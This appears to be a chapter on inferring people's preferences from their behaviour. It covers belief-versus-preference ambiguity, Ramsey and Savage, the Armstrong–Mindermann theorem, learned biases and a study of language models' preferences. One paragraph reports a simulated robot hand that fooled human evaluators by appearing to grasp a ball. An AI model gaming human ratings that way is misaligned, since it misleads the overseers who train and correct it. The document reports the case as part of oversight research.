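The two-environment theorem assumes that only the environment changes. This can be partly checked, because there are usually more equations than unknowns and sometimes no reward fits both records. In the home-and-park world, for example, closing the road must change the log odds of choosing the park by the same amount in both places. But the records can pass this check even when the premises are false.

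The assumption of a shared reward is most plausible for one person over a short time. Studies with several "experts" often pool different people, which can mislead the observer. If the observer watches the original person on the open road and the hill-walker on the closed one, the combined record fits a single hill-walker perfectly, because the two behave identically on the open road. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the original person hates the climb home. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through changing surroundings, which avoids this mistake, but the person's tastes may change over that time. Varying the discount factor is harder to defend, because something that makes a person much less patient, such as an illness or a sudden debt, is likely to change what they want as well.

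The choice rule can also change between environments. Suppose the hill-walker becomes more erratic when the road closes, and their temperature rises from 1 to 2. They then try to leave home 90 per cent of the time instead of 99. An observer who still assumes a temperature of 1 calculates a value gap of −1.5 instead of −4, and the check detects nothing. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the idealised softmax model. Their results also hold for a wider family of choice rules, but the observer still has to know which rule applies.

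The theorem is most useful when the environments differ greatly, but that is also when these premises are least likely to hold. A slight change, such as one failed trip in ten, probably leaves a person's tastes and habits alone, but it hardly separates the candidates. A change drastic enough to separate them well also puts the person in a situation they have little experience of.

Inexperience mainly affects beliefs. Economists call the assumption that people know the true dynamics *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. It is reasonable for a commuter's daily route but much less so in the first days after a closure. Suppose the person hasn't heard that the road is closed and still chooses the park 71 per cent of the time. The only reward, up to a constant, that fits the same policy on both the open and the closed road is the logarithm of the policy. The observer,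 who knows about the closure, would conclude with apparent certainty that the person gives no thought to where their actions lead, when in fact the person wants to reach the park and wrongly believes they can.

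## Telling preferences apart from beliefs

Every action reflects both a belief and a desire, so an observer who is wrong about one will usually misjudge the other, as with the person who hadn't heard that the road was closed. If the observer doesn't know what the person believes, different preferences could explain even a choice between two counters in a café.

### Two customers at the same counter

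Suppose the café serves one hot drink a day, either coffee at the left-hand counter or tea at the right-hand one. Customers have to pick a counter before they can see which drink is on, and they get nothing if they pick the wrong one. Write $b$ for a customer's *subjective probability*, or degree of belief, that today is a coffee day. No drink is worth 0. Under the softmax rule at a temperature of 1,

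$$\log\frac{P(\text{coffee counter})}{P(\text{tea counter})}=b\,u(\text{coffee})-(1-b)\,u(\text{tea}),$$

where $u$ is the value of each drink to the customer.

Anna thinks the two drinks are equally likely and values coffee at 4 and tea at 2. The right-hand side is then $2-1=1$. Ben thinks coffee is 80 per cent likely and values coffee at 2 and tea at 3, which gives $1.6-0.6=1$. Both go to the coffee counter 73 per cent of the time, yet Anna prefers coffee and Ben prefers tea. If the café put both drinks on one counter, Anna would take coffee 88 per cent of the time and Ben 27 per cent.

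Any belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits the 73 per cent, given suitable values for the drinks, because the observer has one equation and three unknowns. The same problem arises in the home-and-park world, where an observer who assumes only the softmax rule and its temperature has to infer four rewards, four transition probabilities as the person imagines them, and a discount factor from a policy with two free numbers. Rawat and Rust give the general version of this count. The choices alone can't favour one explanation, but prior expectations about what people tend to believe and want can, as they do in psychologists' models of joint inference.

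### Ramsey's coin

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to separate preferences from beliefs in an essay published in 1931, after his death. The observer first finds a proposition that the person thinks is as likely to be true as false, then uses it to measure the person's preferences and other beliefs. The proposition must be *ethically neutral*, Ramsey's term for one that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. To test whether the person thinks heads has a probability of one half, the observer offers two gambles: coffee on heads and tea on tails, or tea on heads and coffee on tails. Someone who prefers one drink to the other, but is indifferent between these gambles, must think heads and tails equally likely.

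MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, set out the next step. Suppose the person is also indifferent between "$w_1$ on heads, $w_4$ on tails" and "$w_2$ on heads, $w_3$ on tails", where each $w$ is some outcome. Both sides contain the same factor of a half, which cancels, leaving

$$u(w_1)-u(w_2)=u(w_3)-u(w_4).$$

The observer now knows that two differences in value are equal, and can build a whole scale of value from such differences without knowing any of the person's other beliefs.

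If the café's staff announce that a coin toss will decide the day's drink, Anna still goes to the coffee counter 73 per cent of the time, but Ben's rate falls to 38 per cent. Offering each of them a choice between "coffee on heads" and nothing then gives the value they place on coffee, since the log odds of choosing the coffee option equal half that value. Once the observer knows the values of both drinks, their 73 per cent rate on ordinary days gives their beliefs, 0.5 for Anna and 0.8 for Ben.

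### When the same prize is worth more on some days

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to do without the special coin. His theorem starts from a person's preferences between *acts*, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for each event and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. It therefore seems possible to infer both beliefs and desires from choices alone.

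The café can imitate this with vouchers. Suppose customers who pick the coffee counter on a coffee day receive a voucher worth 1 to them. Anna's log odds rise by 0.5 and Ben's by 0.8. The same voucher at the tea counter on tea days lowers Anna's by 0.5 and Ben's by 0.2. The ratio of the two effects is $b/(1-b)$, so the observer can calculate each belief without knowing what the voucher is worth, as long as it is worth the same on both kinds of day.

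Clara breaks this condition. Like Ben, she thinks coffee is 80 per cent likely, but everything matters four times as much to her on tea days, perhaps because those days are cold. Coffee on a coffee day is worth 2.5 to her and tea on a tea day is worth 5, while the voucher is worth 0.625 on a coffee day and 2.5 on a tea day. Multiplying these values by her probabilities gives 2 for coffee, 1 for tea and 0.5 for either voucher, the same as for Anna, so we cannot tell Clara from Anna by any bet on the day's drink.

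Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general construction. Write $p(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ and $q(s)$ for any other assignment of positive probabilities. Then

$$p(s)\,u(x)=q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)\right].$$

Choices depend only on the product, so a person with beliefs $q$ and the utility in square brackets behaves exactly like one with beliefs $p$ and utility $u$. Savage's axioms allow both combinations. They require the person to rank prizes in the same order in every state, which Clara does, but they don't require the prizes to matter equally in every state.

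An example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, which Baccelli retells, makes the choice between the two descriptions look arbitrary. Prizes come in francs and crowns, and a crown is worth one franc if the event happens and two francs if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a franc always has the same value to the person infers that they give the event a probability of one half. Another observer, who assumes this of crowns, infers a probability of one third from the same choices.

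Ramsey's coin has the same weakness. A person who thought heads had a probability of one third, but cared twice as much about prizes when the coin landed heads, would also be indifferent between the two gambles. Ramsey excluded such people by requiring the proposition to be ethically neutral, but Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem away. The assumption is harmless for coins but much less so for illness or unemployment, which change what money can do for a person. An insurer would most like to know people's beliefs about those events.

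Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, concluded that probabilities derived from choices need not represent what a person believes, even when the choices satisfy every axiom. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, proposed also observing actions that change the odds. Suppose someone can diet to lower their risk of a heart attack, and holds an insurance policy that pays out if they have one. If the payout would leave them as well off ill as healthy, they gain nothing by lowering the risk. An observer can vary the policy until the risk stops affecting the person's choices. This identifies payments that leave the person equally well off in both states, which the observer can then use as prizes instead of equal sums of money.

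This remedy works only when people can influence the event, so it can't identify their beliefs about the weather. According to Baccelli, many decision theorists think choices can reveal beliefs only when people have such influence. Baccelli disagrees, arguing that some models of choice other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem. Asking people what they believe would be simpler, but researchers in the revealed-preference tradition don't accept verbal reports as evidence.

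### Taking the beliefs from the world

Applied economists usually take a shorter route. They assume rational expectations, measure the true probabilities and use them as the person's beliefs. Suppose the café's records show that coffee is on 80 per cent of weekdays and half of all weekend days. Ben knows this, and goes to the coffee counter 73 per cent of the time on weekdays and 38 per cent at weekends. The observer has two equations,

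$$0.8\,u(\text{coffee})-0.2\,u(\text{tea})=1,\qquad 0.5\,u(\text{coffee})-0.5\,u(\text{tea})=-0.5,$$

and their only solution is the correct one, 2 for coffee and 3 for tea.

Anna has never noticed the pattern and thinks the drinks are equally likely every day, so she goes to the coffee counter 73 per cent of the time throughout the week. The observer replaces the −0.5 with 1, solves the equations again, and finds that coffee is worth 1 to her and tea −1. These values fit her choices perfectly, but the observer has mistaken her false belief for a dislike of tea. The values imply that she would refuse a free cup of tea 73 per cent of the time, when in fact she would accept it 88 per cent of the time.

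According to work that Rawat and Rust cite, economists can identify even the discount factor if they assume rational expectations and restrict the reward in certain ways. But even correct beliefs depend on what information people have. If customers could read on a sign outside the café which drink was being served that day, their beliefs would be correct, but it would be wrong to assume that those beliefs matched the overall frequency of coffee days.

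An observer who already knows what Anna's drinks are worth to her can instead solve the original equation for her belief, $b$. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that did this for professional tennis players. The state is the score within a game and the action is the direction of the serve. The study took the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, it recovered how the servers thought each direction affected their chances.

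Tennis suits the method because the rules define winning and professionals care a great deal about it. The recovered beliefs still depend on the assumption that players care only about winning. A player who avoided wide serves to protect a sore shoulder would look like one who underestimated how well wide serves work.

### Beliefs about somewhere new

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that a known reward and correct beliefs are not enough to predict an agent's choices in every environment. The agent in the paper is an AI system that maximises expected utility according to an internal model of what causes what. The observer sees how each decision turns out in a familiar environment, including the utility, and assumes that the agent is *grounded* there, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct. The observer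 does not know the agent's beliefs about why the decisions have those effects.

In their medical example, the system chooses between treatments A and B. A works for 60 per cent of patients and B for 40 per cent. Two in five patients have a certain blood pressure, and for them A always works and B works half the time. Doctors now want to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that same level.

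For the two fifths of patients who would have been at that level anyway, the data show how often each treatment works. Successes in this group make up 0.4 of all cases under A and 0.2 under B, an advantage of 0.2 for A. Nobody has seen how the other three fifths respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The agent may believe that A would cure all of them and B none, or the reverse, so this group could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6 to A's advantage. The agent's overall preference for A over B therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and could favour either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit all the data. In one, A would work for 80 per cent of the new patients and B for 20 per cent. In the other, A would work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent.

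The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let $Y=1$ mean success and let $z$ be the condition that the new environment imposes on everyone. If the agent knows nothing else about the case, the observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if some alternative $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1,z)-P_{d^*}(Y=1,z)>1-P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left-hand side is the alternative's known advantage in cases that already met the condition, and the right-hand side is the share of cases that didn't. In the example, 0.2 is less than 0.6, so the observer can't rule out B. If nine patients in ten had already been at the relevant blood pressure, an advantage of just over 0.1 would have been enough to rule it out.

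Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the agent's beliefs about the familiar environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, its past behaviour does not rule out any value. The observer may also be unsure what the agent is pursuing. If the agent has its own notion of health, which agrees with at least 90 per cent of the recorded successes, its preference for A lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer assumes no link between the records and the agent's goal, the range is −1 to 1, the widest possible.

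These are worst-case bounds, because they allow every internal model that fits the data. The range is narrower if the observer can defend an assumption about causes, for instance that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery among otherwise similar patients. Watching the agent in more environments also helps, because otherwise its first choices in a new one depend on beliefs that its behaviour has not yet revealed.

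### Forgetful agents and mistaken evaluators

Beliefs can also be wrong in familiar surroundings, because people forget. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent whose memories of what it saw decay over time. The agent forms its beliefs from its remaining memories and chooses by the softmax rule. For example, someone who has forgotten where they left their phone may look in several unlikely places. An observer who assumed they remembered might conclude that they were in no hurry to find it.

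Zhu and colleagues tested whether an observer could work out how forgetful such an agent is. In their simulation, the agent sees an object in one room of a T-shaped maze and must remember it to choose the correct arm later. The observer considers several possible rates of forgetting, simulates many possible memories for each, and gives more weight to those that make the agent's actual moves likely. This recovered the true rate from fewer than 100 steps. But the observer was given the maze, the goal and the general form of the forgetting. Without the goal, a turn into the wrong arm could also have meant that the agent wanted to go there. The agent also plans well with the memories it has, whereas in people poor planning can produce the same wrong turn.

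Mistaken beliefs cause a different problem when people judge behaviour instead of acting themselves. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, from which they infer what people want. In one early case, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to have grasped it. Anyone who ignored this mistake would infer from the ratings that the evaluators wanted the hand to be in front of the ball.

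Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the rating to the behaviour that the evaluator believed they saw. In their theory, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If $\epsilon_i(o)$ is the degree to which the evaluator believes feature $i$ is present after seeing video $o$, and $R_i$ is how much they value that feature, their rating is

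$$G(o)=\sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i.$$

An observer who knows an evaluator's beliefs $\epsilon$ can solve for their values $R$ if those beliefs vary enough between videos. Suppose the evaluator values grasping the ball at 3 and squashing it at −5. If the camera angle always hides the squashing, they always believe that the ball is intact, and any value for squashing fits their ratings. If they believe, rightly or wrongly, that one video shows a grasp and another shows a grasp that squashes the ball, they rate the videos 3 and −2, and the difference between the ratings gives the value of squashing, −5. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs vary enough, in the sense that adding and scaling them can reproduce every combination of features that really occurs.

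Lang and Forré show that an inexact model of a person's beliefs can be enough to identify their preferences, if the model is flexible enough to express the true one. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but don't test this.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a wrong assumption about what a person believes. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related case in which the observer can't see everything that happened and has to reconstruct it with an imperfect model. They separate the resulting error in the reward into several parts. The part due to too few human comparisons shrinks as people supply more, but the part due to the imperfect model remains until the model improves. In the café, an observer who knows that tea is worth 2 to Anna, but wrongly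 thinks she considers coffee 80 per cent likely, will conclude that coffee is worth 1.75 to her instead of 4, however many of her visits they record.

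## Telling preferences apart from planning errors

Even when the observer knows exactly what a person believes, and all of it is true, the person may still act against their own preferences out of habit, haste or temptation. In the home-and-park world, this can happen even though the person knows that the road is open and that every trip succeeds. The observer therefore has to decide which parts of the behaviour reflect what the person wants and which parts are mistakes. An observer who uses the softmax rule assumes in advance that mistakes are noise. Without any assumption about mistakes, even a complete record of behaviour is compatible with every possible reward.

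### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a *planner-reward pair* $(p,r)$. The planner $p$ takes any reward and returns a policy. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(r)=\pi.$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and the environment completely, and looks for a compatible planner and reward. The first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $r$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(r)=\pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. This $p$ is allowed because the definition doesn't require a planner to use the reward.

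Suppose the person always walks to the park at the first opportunity and stays there. The sensible explanation is that they like the park and plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit this behaviour equally well. The first pairs the planner from the proof, which they call *indifferent*, with a reward of zero everywhere. The second pairs a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward $r_\pi$ of 1 for every action the person takes and 0 for every other. The third pairs an *anti-greedy* planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with $-r_\pi$.

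A further pair reverses the sensible explanation itself. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $(-p)(r)=p(-r)$. Then

$$(-p)(-r)=p(r)=\pi,$$

so whenever a pair fits the behaviour, the pair with the opposite reward fits too.

| Planner | Reward | Why the person goes to the park | Best plan for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for each step in the park | They like the park and plan well | Go to the park and stay |
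| Indifferent | 0 everywhere | They want nothing, and would go whatever they wanted | Any plan is as good as another |
| Greedy | 1 for each action they take | They enjoy each action for its own sake and never look ahead | Carry on as they are |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for each action they take | They dislike each action and take it for that reason | Stay at home |
| Negated rational | −1 for each step in the park | They hate the park and are expert at getting what they hate | Stay at home |

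The softmax rule can also be negated. If the temperature is −1 instead of 1, worse actions become more likely than better ones, and reversing the sign of every reward restores the original probabilities. Someone who chooses the park 71 per cent of the time may therefore have a temperature of 1 and value a step there at 1 more than a step at home, or have a temperature of −1 and value it at 1 less. Every calculation so far has assumed a positive temperature, which is extremely reasonable but isn't supported by the record of choices.

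Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption like this *normative*. It concerns what counts as a reasonable preference or as a mistake, and an observer cannot derive it from behaviour alone. They compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is alone.

### Why more observation does not help

A second environment can remove the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping, but it may not remove the ambiguity between preferences and planning errors, because a planner can respond to the environment as well as to the reward. When the road closes, the original person's attempts to leave home fall from 71 to 50 per cent, and an indifferent planner can return the same two figures. The negated pair, with a temperature of −1 and the opposite reward, gives the right probabilities in every possible environment without adjustment, so no experiment can show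 whether the person likes the park or hates it.

In the natural sciences this kind of ambiguity is harmless. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which defends Armstrong and Mindermann's result, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist who used the angel theory would lose nothing, because it makes all the same predictions. But an assistant who acts on the wrong theory of someone's preferences can do a lot of harm. A commenter on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. On one theory, drinking coffee is a mistake because the person would rather not depend on it, and an assistant should help them cut down. On another, the mistake is not taking heroin, since the person would clearly want it once they had tried it. Each theory can fit the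 same behaviour, given a suitable account of the person's irrationality.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 to show how much an assistant stands to lose. Write $V_r^{\pi}$ for the total discounted reward that a plan $\pi$ can expect under $r$, and $V_r^{*}$ for the most that any plan can expect. The *regret* of the plan is the difference, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,r)=V_r^{*}-V_r^{\pi}$. If the reward could be anything between −1 and 1 for each action, then every plan $\pi$ satisfies

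$$\max_{r}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,r)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',\,r}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',r).$$

In words, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which the loss is at least half of the worst loss possible.

The half in the bound comes from comparing a reward with its negative. Suppose the assistant chooses a plan for the person, who is at home. If each step in the park is worth 1, staying at home permanently has a regret of 9. If each step there is worth −1, going to the park and staying there has a regret of 9. Whatever a plan gains under one of these rewards it loses under the other, so its two regrets always add up to 9, and at least one of them is 4.5 or more. The same reasoning applies to any reward and its negative. The bound describes only the worst case, so an assistant could disregard it if it already thought the person was very unlikely to hate the park. The record of behaviour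 can't make that explanation any less likely than it was at the start.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. In their paper's main contribution, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple planner-reward pairs doesn't rule out the absurd ones.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program in a programming language $L$ that outputs a description of $x$. The corresponding simplicity prior halves an object's probability for each extra bit of complexity.

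Take any compatible pair, including the simplest one. A short program can apply its planner to its reward, which gives $\pi$. From $\pi$, other short programs can build the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner is just the instruction to return $\pi$, and the greedy planner needs only a loop that finds the largest reward, along with a reward that checks whether $\pi$ takes the action in question. If these steps never add more than $c$ bits, then

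$$K_L(\text{degenerate pair})\ \le\ K_L(p,r)+c\qquad\text{for every compatible pair }(p,r).$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore within $c$ bits of the simplest explanation. Negating a pair also changes its complexity by at most $c$ bits, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

These results are proven only for languages in which the steps take at most $c$ bits for some small $c$. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The assumption that $c$ is small is easy to accept for ordinary programming languages, in which all the steps take a few lines.

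The remaining claim, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", and having one would largely solve the problem. They offer three kinds of evidence. First, human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected what they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the reason the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and between people, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument, so a sensible pair contains choices that are not in the policy. Third, people have failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality.

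Much of the conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. If the sensible pair were very simple, the degenerate pairs would still be within $c$ bits of it, and its negation would still be about as simple, so Occam's razor would be a weak guide. If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor is a bad guide, because it favours the degenerate pairs. The size of $c$ matters, since a difference of ten bits changes the prior probability by a factor of about 1,000. But the advantage could go either way, because an instruction to minimise costs is as easy to write as one to maximise rewards.

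NIPS accepted the paper and published the referees' reports under the same title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). One referee objected that the submitted version simply assumed the sensible pair was complex, and that its constant might be so large that "among the simplest" meant very little. The reply persuaded the referee on the first point, but the referee still thought the theorem about regret added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and advised putting more emphasis on simplicity.

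### Ways around the theorem

The theorem allows planners that nobody would take seriously, such as one that expertly pursues what a person hates. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that real people don't plan this way, but they argue that ruling out such planners takes a normative assumption, and they suggest looking for the smallest set of assumptions that is enough. The theorem doesn't show that this set is large. Assuming that the temperature is positive, for example, rules out the negated softmax pair.

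Another response is to change what the simplicity prior measures. Penalising only complicated rewards still allows the indifferent planner, because its reward is the simplest possible. Penalising only complicated planners still allows the greedy planner, which is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, in which the person might be indifferent at home and greedy in the park. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

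Evidence about a person's internal reasoning is more promising, as their poker example shows. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. An observer who could read her decision procedure would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, or from Bob's manner and called when they were bad.

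This works only if the observer can tell which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning. Variable names may show this in a computer program, but a brain has no such labels. Evidence from brains can therefore help separate preferences from errors only if the observer assumes which brain processes represent wanting. In practice, an observer might instead wait until Alice knows what Bob is holding and see what she does. This assumes that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

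Observing many people instead of one doesn't separate preferences from planning errors. It only makes the policy bigger, and an indifferent planner can return the behaviour of a million people as easily as that of one. Comparisons between people become informative once the observer assumes that they have something in common, such as similar wants and different biases. Asking people what they want has the same problem, because an answer is also an action. If a planner reverses everything else a person does, it can also reverse what they say, so someone who claims to love the park might hate it. To believe the answer, the observer has to assume that people are honest and know what they want.

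People constantly make judgements like these about each other, and they often agree. The theorem also applies to human observers, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, perhaps because they share so much context.

### Learning a bias along with a reward

If the observer assumes the planner belongs to a particular family, the behaviour may determine both the bias and the reward. One such family is *hyperbolic discounting*, a common model of temptation and procrastination, which multiplies the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ measures the strength of the effect. With $k=1$ and steps of one day, someone prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they prefer \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow.

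Suppose a visit to the park takes an effort that costs 2 immediately and brings an enjoyment of 3 one step later. A person with $k=1$ who decides in the morning counts the enjoyment as only 1.5. The log odds of going are $1.5-2=-0.5$, so they go 38 per cent of the time. If they have to commit themselves the evening before, the effort is one step away and the enjoyment two, and the log odds are $3/3-2/2=0$, so they agree to go half the time. An observer who knows the cost of the effort, the temperature and the form of the discounting has two equations for the enjoyment $u$ and the bias $k$:

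$$\frac{u}{1+k}-2=-0.5,\qquad \frac{u}{1+2k}-\frac{2}{1+k}=0.$$

The only solution in which $k$ is not negative is the correct one, $u=3$ and $k=1$.

The inference depends largely on considering only hyperbolic discounters. An unbiased person who valued a visit at 1.5 and got an extra 0.5 from having a plan for the next day would behave in the same way. Calling $k$ a bias also makes the normative assumption that the person's undiscounted values are their real preferences and the morning's reluctance is an error.

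Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied the same idea to simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The options are a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Some of the simulated people are naive, so they set off for the café, pass a doughnut shop and give in to temptation. Others are sophisticated, so they foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid the shop. The observer considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, discounting and random noise, and gives more weight to those that make the observed walks likely.

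In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on another. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version of the model without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, of whom 54 per cent, with a margin of error of 7 points, thought the person preferred the café. That isn't a clear majority, but if people equated preference with frequency, nearly all of them would have chosen doughnuts. In another test, where the person might not know what was open, people's explanations involved preferences or false beliefs more often than temptation, and the model favoured the same explanations. This agreement suggests that the model captures some of the assumptions people make about each other, but it doesn't show that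 those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it to reproduce the behaviour of simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. The demonstrators included perfect planners, hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and planners that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, with a noisy version of each. Because an unrestricted planner can fit any reward, Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to rational. In the second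 case, they first trained the network to imitate a rational planner and then adjusted the planner and the reward together.

They scored each method by planning perfectly for the reward it had inferred and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned. The averages over all demonstrators were as follows.

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
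| Assume softmax choices | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting near rational | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that start | 2.6% |

The last row is a practical example of the theorem. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, the network without the near-rational start inferred almost useless rewards, even though it correctly predicted the demonstrator's actions in new grids 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the network with that start.

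The neural network's flexibility also had a drawback. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 98.1 per cent for an exact planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, observers would need to compromise between learning everything from data and building in known human biases.

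A bias that the observer knows about can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie in different directions near a hole, and the observer doesn't know which is more valuable. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever it is, which reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the more valuable reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

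### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that the planner stays the same while the observer watches. But someone new to a town tries several cafés before settling on one, and their early choices are poor evidence of what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences when the person sees the reward of each choice but the observer sees only the choices.

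They first assume only that the person has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. This excludes the anti-greedy planner in any situation where the choices matter, but the same behaviour can still fit very different rewards. Suppose the newcomer goes to the same café every day from the start. The newcomer has no regret if that café is the only good one, or if all the cafés are equally good. Any guess about the rewards will be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, however long the observer watches. The observer can learn which option is best, by assuming that it is the one the person chose last, but in general can learn nothing about the other options.

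Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assume that the person makes softmax choices based on estimates that converge to the true rewards. The observer can then use the overall choice frequencies, because early mistakes count for less as the record grows. Suppose the newcomer picks between two cafés at random for 100 days and then settles at 71 per cent for one of them, which implies a difference in value of 0.9. The log odds of the whole record, including the learning period, give an estimate of 0.80 after 1,000 days and 0.89 after 10,000. For one-off choices like this, the method recovers the rewards up to a constant. When choices affect later states, it recovers the long-run values of actions in each state, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

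The assumption that people's estimates converge to the truth is normative too. A smoker's choices may settle into a stable pattern after years, but the observer still has to decide whether the smoker has learned what they like or has become addicted. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that perfect softmax choices require perfect knowledge of the values, which is hard to reconcile with the limits of human reasoning.

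### Preferences and errors in language models

With language models, researchers can test joint inference on agents whose intended preferences they chose themselves. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models instructions describing 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about one's own payoff or caring about the environment and equality. The models played three games about shared resources with a scripted partner. The instructions for each game disclosed the partner's rule, so false beliefs were less likely to explain the models' choices.

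The researchers represented preferences as weights on the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They represented decision errors with five other numbers: how closely choices follow the estimated values, how much the future counts, how often the model looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. Doubling every preference weight and halving the first of these numbers would leave the choice probabilities unchanged, so they fixed the total size of the main weights at 1. They estimated the weights and error numbers together from up to 1,400 plays for each combination of model, instructions and game.

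The estimated weights correlated well with the intended ones (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game). Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than fixing the preferences at their intended values and estimating only the errors. But the same instructions could lead to very different estimates in different games. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.985 in a game about avoiding a collective loss and 0.423 in a game about sharing a limited stock. With no instructions about priorities, all three models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in standard one-off tests of preferences, but almost none in the games.

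These differences could mean that the models' preferences change with the setting, or that the five kinds of error leave something out. The method can't show which explanation is right. It also starts from prior probabilities that favour nearly rational choices, much as Shah and colleagues started their network near rationality. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making together does not establish a unique way to separate them.

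### When the choice rule is slightly wrong

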